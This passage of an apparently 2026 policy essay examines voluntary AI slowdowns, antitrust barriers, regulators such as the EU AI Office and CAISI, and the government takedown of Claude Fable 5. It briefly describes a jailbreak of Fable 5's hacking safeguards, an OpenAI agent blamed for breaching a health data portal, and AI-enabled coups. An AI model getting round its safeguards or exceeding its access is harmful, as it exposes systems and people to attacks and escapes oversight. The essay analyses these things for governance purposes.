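Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed agreement the same day. Altman also promised that OpenAI would do the same, calling independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both had assessors at work by November, with the limits described in the previous section. This is the best evidence for a race to the top, because Anthropic committed itself without conditions and its closest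 competitor matched it within hours. But evaluators cost a developer little revenue. The second step would cost a lot, and no developer has publicly accepted a limit that depends on what another developer does.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four things, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

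1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator will check the same things from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive everyone's reports and make sure the company acts on them.

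*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord adds no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg welcomed it as a significant step. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord does well on one of the six jobs in the first section, bringing in the parties that matter, because it includes the leading American developers. It does badly on the other five. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually produce common rules. But the four promises include no slower pace and no penalty for breaking them. Nvidia,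 for example, did not promise to withhold its chips from a signatory that broke its word.

The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Voluntary practices can help with that even if companies follow them unevenly, because legislators find it easier to require something the industry has already shown to be workable.

### Anthropic's delay

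On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run of its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It has also begun to train its most sensitive models on restricted clusters of computers, which make the weights harder to steal.

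This delay was a greater sacrifice than inviting evaluators in. The leading score on Epoch AI's index rises by 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress amounts to about 1.6 points, or half the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models that spring. That is probably an upper estimate, because smaller research projects are continuing, according to UA.News. Amodei said the delay would last longer if he wasn't satisfied with the company's security by January.

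Anthropic also adopted a short waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model, it will use the model for safety and security work but not for research that makes AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of everybody. He suggested that Anthropic's period might grow, and a company trying out a new procedure could sensibly start small. But we would also expect such a gap if developers lose much more by waiting alone than by waiting together.

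OpenAI replied within hours but did not announce a delay of its own. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A developer would have to show that it could handle the risks of one level before it moved to the next. They suggested measuring a model's level by how well it predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that labs calculate this measure differently, which makes comparison hard. According to UA.News, the proposal does not specify what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

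### When agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Antitrust law gives American developers a better excuse for not reaching a joint agreement than mutual distrust does. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, without considering any justification. In a joint pause, competitors would agree to stop making and selling something for a while, so a court could treat it as a limit on output.

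Competitors may not be able to defend an agreement under antitrust law by arguing that competition is dangerous. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because competing on price would lead to shoddy and unsafe work. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

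Felstead applies the law to the four versions of a coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed. A developer that pauses voluntarily takes little legal risk, because it has agreed to nothing. A contract between developers carries the most risk. If each developer instead signs separately with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still stops another's work. If a statute orders developers to pause, the legal risk largely disappears, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Features such as verification and penalties for cheating make a pause reliable, but they also prove that an agreement exists.

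On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country and claim that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. As evidence of an agreement, they cite the executives' public statements of 12 September and the employees' July letter. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

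The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their evidence of a deal looks thin, since praising a rival's essay is not the same as promising to sell less. But even a weak case can make lawyers at the four companies nervous about further conversations between them.

The effect is clearest in the first section's assurance game, where two developers who trusted each other each gained 2 units by taking care. If agreeing to take care exposes each to an expected legal cost of more than 2 units, they do better to cut corners, however much they trust each other. They could still legally take care without an agreement, but each would then have to be more than two-thirds confident that the other would too.

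### Whether developers need an exemption

Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The law firm Holland & Knight finds that existing protections, such as a statute on joint research, only partly cover such agreements. It advises that a court would view a promise to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together.

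Officials of both parties doubt that an antitrust exemption is necessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their remarks. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also sees more room for joint work than the debate suggests.

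Altman seemed to agree that the companies could begin. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him as saying that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption or a new law.

The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of coordination. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that companies could properly share technical information about cyber threats, and the same reasoning would probably cover sharing news of a dangerous flaw in a model. Mondaq warns that the 2014 guidance does not settle whether competitors may coordinate their pace of development or their release dates. Kanter also said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. This is reasonable for dangers to a company's own customers, but it doesn't address a risk that remains when one company takes care and another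 doesn't.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts the business group consulted rejected a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. One expert cited a long record of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Some smaller technology companies also fear that an exemption would strengthen the largest ones, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

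Guidance from the Justice Department is probably the most practical compromise. The department can review a specific plan and say in advance whether it intends to sue, which would give developers some confidence without letting them agree on whatever they like. Its answer would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, though it might persuade a court.

American developers therefore depend on the state even for an agreement that no official would enforce. The government could order a slowdown or permit one, but so far it has left the legality of one in doubt. The failure to agree on a slower pace is therefore due in part to antitrust law rather than to developers' unwillingness to cooperate. Nobody can say how large that part is, because the companies have never had clear permission to slow down together, so their willingness hasn't been tested.

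### What explains the restraint

In 2026, two fierce competitors stopped valuable work and gave outsiders access when no law required it, which supports Amodei and others who believe in voluntary action. But in every case in the table except the last, a company held back after its own models had misbehaved, which it might do simply to avoid another accident. It would also be concerned about lawsuits, since California sued OpenAI two weeks before the announcements of 30 November. Sacks, who opposes regulation, likewise expected that liability and customers' worries would make a slowdown good business.

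Others suspect that Anthropic had its investors in mind. When the company called in June for the option of a pause, the AI researcher Gary Marcus dismissed the call as rhetoric that required no sacrifice and was "perfectly timed for the IPO", its first sale of shares to the public, according to The Executive Brief. The Next Web notes that Anthropic had cited safety when it held back its strongest model, but that it brought out a version of that model just four days before it filed for the sale. The November delay fits this explanation less well, because Anthropic announced it 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had already raised $81 billion. Still, a reputation for caution may attract customers, and a company with that much new money can afford to wait six weeks.

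All of these pauses may also be too short for us to learn much from them. Amodei wanted to gain a year or two, and six weeks is 6% to 12% of that. Even a developer that cared only about winning might accept a six-week pause to fix its security, since a thief who stole its weights would take away its lead.

These explanations predict different behaviour over a longer period.

| Why a developer holds back | When it should hold back | When it should resume |
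|---|---|---|
| It expects its rivals to do the same | When they do, even if its own models have caused no trouble | When they stop |
| It fears accidents and lawsuits | After an incident | When it has fixed the fault or the legal danger has passed |
| It wants to reassure customers and investors | When waiting costs little | When a rival starts to win its customers |

January will be a small test. If Anthropic published the security standard it wants to reach, its evaluators could report whether it had met the standard when training began. If the company kept waiting after a competitor released a better model, that would be informative. A still better test would be whether a developer with no recent incident held back a finished model it was ready to sell because of an earlier promise, even though it knew a rival was about to overtake it.

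Even that would show only that one company keeps its word. Evidence of coordination would be a second developer changing its schedule because the first had waited, and changing it back if the first stopped waiting. The subscribers' lawyers are looking for the same evidence, so developers who coordinated this way would have good reason to hide it.

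## Whether existing states can do the job

Developers held back only briefly in 2026, and each did so separately, but governments would not necessarily have done better. A government may not understand the technology, may not want to act, may favour the industry it oversees, or may have no power over the developer that matters. Any one of these problems could leave the public unprotected.

### Powers in Brussels, expertise in London

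The European Union has given its regulator the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. It can demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

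A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could therefore owe $1.5 billion. If it had an even chance of getting caught, the fine would deter only breaches worth less than $750 million to it, and a lead over its rivals could be worth far more. Losing the European market would hurt more, but the threat of exclusion becomes less believable as European businesses come to depend on the product.

The office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set covered models' safety and security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. By late November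 the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These requests show that the office will investigate, but because they come before formal proceedings, they are little evidence of whether it will punish companies.

It is also short of people. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 more, who will monitor companies including OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

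Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more expertise than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but no direct regulatory powers. Developers let it test their models by agreement. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's published safety notes for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

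| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | Comes from the Commission's budget | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan |
| Staff | 36 evaluating models in July, with 38 more joining the office | More than three times CAISI's | Small, with no permanent head |
| Powers over developers | Documents, tests, corrections, fines, market access | None | None |
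| Use so far | Information requests since August | Tests before release, with published findings | Tests before release, unpublished since June |

CAISI is in the same country as the leading developers, but it has the least money. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that even a limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, planned to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, a bill in Congress would provide $20 million, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers at a hearing that it is hard to recruit people who could earn much more in industry.

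More money would not make the centre independent. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, which led Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) to write to officials. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), officials at the centre have recently had to report informally to a White House office. Withholding the assessments matters because a test can help developers trust one another only if they see the result.

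### Eighteen days without Fable 5

American officials have nevertheless shown that they can compel a developer quickly. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards against misuse for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive raised the problem with White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

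The next day, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter followed at about 5:20 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, and the ban covered some of its own staff, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

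Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) recounts David Sacks's account of the government's side. He said the jailbreak opened a way to Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, that officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that they acted "reluctantly" when he refused. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the government was also motivated by a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this in the talks about the jailbreak.

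In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and had found a few minor flaws that were already known. Later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that every model it tested could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report, including Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. It trained a new filter anyway, which blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests.

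Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts, since Anthropic was losing sales and officials had to defend a drastic order. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who was shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. The government closed a serious security hole within a day of hearing about it if Sacks was right, but if Anthropic's tests were sound, the order did little to stop attackers, who could have used a Chinese model that American officials cannot withdraw.

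CAISI was the obvious body to settle this. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown but had little influence on the decision, which emerged from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own specialists doubted the case for its order.

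The order's legal basis was also weak, according to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who told Herrera and Nolan that officials had relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon had called officials about Fable. Some may have been worried customers, but a developer's competitors will be tempted to call if doing so can shut down its product for weeks.

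### Governments that don't want a slowdown

The administration that switched off Fable does not want general rules. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that Trump, before his September summit with China's president, opposed new restrictions that might slow AI but insisted that the authorities could step in when needed. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), Kratsios told Congress in January that the United States pushes back against global AI governance at the UN and the G7. A government that intervenes without rules can stop a particular model, but it gives other developers little idea of what would count as a breach.

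Other American authorities are more willing to act. An official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The commission can demand documents and punish companies that deceive their customers, but it has no power to license models. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. An Illinois law already forbids employers to use AI that discriminates against protected groups, though one state can handle that harm alone.

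The Trump administration has tried to block state AI laws. Kratsios argued that a patchwork of state laws favours the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers. That is a reasonable argument for replacing state laws with a federal law, but a much weaker one for having neither.

A government's will can also change quickly. Democrats take over the majority in January, and one technology coalition has already asked the new Congress for AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). But Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

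Pressure from Washington may weaken Europe's will to enforce the AI Act. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Officials deciding whether to fine an American AI developer may have to consider what the fine would cost European exporters.

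### Olson's theory applied to the state

Olson's theory also explains why a state may serve the industry instead of the public. Suppose a safety law would cost each of five developers $1 billion and be worth $50 to each of 300 million people, or $15 billion in all. Suppose also that a $100 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of defeating the law by 20 percentage points. That increase is worth $200 million to each developer, so any one of them would profit from paying for the whole campaign. Preventing it is worth $10 to each citizen, which hardly covers the time it takes to write to a legislator. The public may therefore lose even though it has three times as much at stake as the developers.

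The economist George Stigler took this further in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), where he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" it covers. Companies want the state's power to compel because it can keep out competitors. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

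AI companies face accusations of capture from both directions. Herrera and Nolan recall that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulation as a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Rules can favour incumbents. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. Amodei's June proposal weakens the charge because it would exempt most small companies, but a newcomer would still face the full cost just as it began to catch up.

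Companies can also block or weaken rules. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After the industry lobbied against the bill, the governor signed a version with fines of up to $1 million and $3 million. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules. That is more than 12 times CAISI's annual appropriation. Meta spent over $26 million on federal lobbying that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

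But AI companies disagree about regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Legislators learn more when they hear from companies on both sides than when the industry is united, although neither side has to represent people who don't own an AI company.

Legislatures do sometimes pass laws that burden a few companies for the benefit of millions, so Olson's logic is incomplete. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson attributed such laws to "policy entrepreneurs", who use a scandal to mobilise the public, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. The attack on Hugging Face gave politicians a similar opportunity, and California's attorney general has taken it. But public attention fades while companies lobby every year, so a law passed after a scandal may weaken once the details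 move to an agency that only the industry is watching.

### No state above the states

Even a capable, willing and independent government has limited reach. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for a breach of a government health data portal. Australia can protect its portals better, but it can't inspect a training run in America. The EU has more influence because developers want to sell to its customers, but it has less influence over models that a company uses only internally or that people can download from abroad. The opposite problem arose with Fable, when one country's order took a product away from people everywhere, including allies who had no say.

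An international body could help with some of this. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and in 1993 it reported that North Korea was breaking its obligations but could not make it comply. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many feared in the 1960s. Inspection combined with pressure from powerful states may therefore achieve a good deal without a world government.

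Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked whether one body should govern AI internationally in "Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?" (2020). They compared the record of centralised and fragmented arrangements in fields such as trade and the environment:

- A central body has more political weight and saves countries the cost of attending many separate forums, which helps poorer ones take part.
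- It is also slower and more brittle. The first round of postwar trade talks took under a year, while the Uruguay Round, with over 100 countries, took more than seven.
- Strict rules put countries off joining, and rules that everyone accepts are often weak.
- With several forums, a country can take its business to whichever suits it. That can water down the rules, or get around a forum that is stuck.

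They concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. For frontier AI, this probably favours a narrow body that deals with loss of control and a few kinds of misuse, and leaves privacy or copyright to others. Such a body would also need fewer members at the start, though they would have to include the United States and China.

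Those two governments took a small step on 25 September 2026, when they set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's description, and China's government confirmed both measures. Arab48 notes that the White House document did not specify who would run the channel or which incidents would call for its use. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He still described the channel as being set up.

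An incident channel is much easier to agree on than a slowdown because neither side has to give up any progress. If an American developer's agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, both governments would want China to know quickly that it wasn't a deliberate attack. But the analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a severity threshold. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Barrett's treaty model also gives little reason to expect more where restraint would require each side to give up a great deal.

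### A state strong enough to abuse its power

A government able to stop any developer could use that power for other ends. Before the Fable order, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let its models be used for "any lawful purpose", but the company insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Herrera and Nolan report that the administration then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label no American business had been given before. Sacks denies that this quarrel had anything to do with the June order. Outsiders have no good way to check, because the order didn't rest on published criteria that they could compare with the facts.

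That uncertainty makes enforcement less effective as well as less fair. In the earlier example, a developer gained 1 unit by cutting corners and faced a penalty of 5, so a 30% chance of punishment was enough to deter it. Suppose officials also punish careful developers 15% of the time, by mistake or because they dislike them. Cutting corners now raises the chance of punishment by only 15 percentage points. The expected penalty rises by 0.75 units, less than the 1 unit gained, so the developer does better by cutting corners. It would do better still by working to please officials. One person familiar with the Fable order told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House."

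The larger danger is that AI could let rulers act without people who can refuse to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) that anyone seizing power has always needed such people, including soldiers and officials. AI systems that do their work might not refuse. A government that controlled every frontier model to make AI safe would be well placed to seize power this way, but so would a developer that nobody controlled. The paper's argument therefore supports dividing power over AI between companies, regulators, courts and legislatures more than it supports either side of the dispute over whether a capable state is needed.

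The clear procedure Amodei wants for blocking models could limit such abuse. But hearings and appeals take time, and a model already helping attackers could keep doing so in the meantime. A law could let officials suspend a model at once but make the order lapse after, say, ten days unless they convinced a judge. In June, such a law would have forced the government to produce its evidence about a week before it lifted the controls.

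### AI in government hands

If governments lack staff, AI could do some of the work. In 2025 the British government tried an AI tool called Consult on more than 2,000 public responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and it sorted them into nearly the same themes as officials had. The evidence for AI office assistants is more mixed. In a trial of Microsoft's Copilot, 20,000 British civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But a separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved made staff more productive.

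AI agents would be most useful to an AI regulator for reading far more test records and incident logs than 36 people can. They would probably make mistakes, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation, and mistakes matter more when the organization using the agents can impose penalties. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm while it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Officials had also treated families harshly, so better software alone would not have prevented the scandal.

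A regulator that relies on AI may also come to rely on the companies it oversees, because they make the best models. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised the American government early access to its models, dedicated staff and significant computing power for testing and research. CAISI could do much more with that help than on $15 million a year alone, but it would be examining Anthropic with resources that Anthropic could withdraw.
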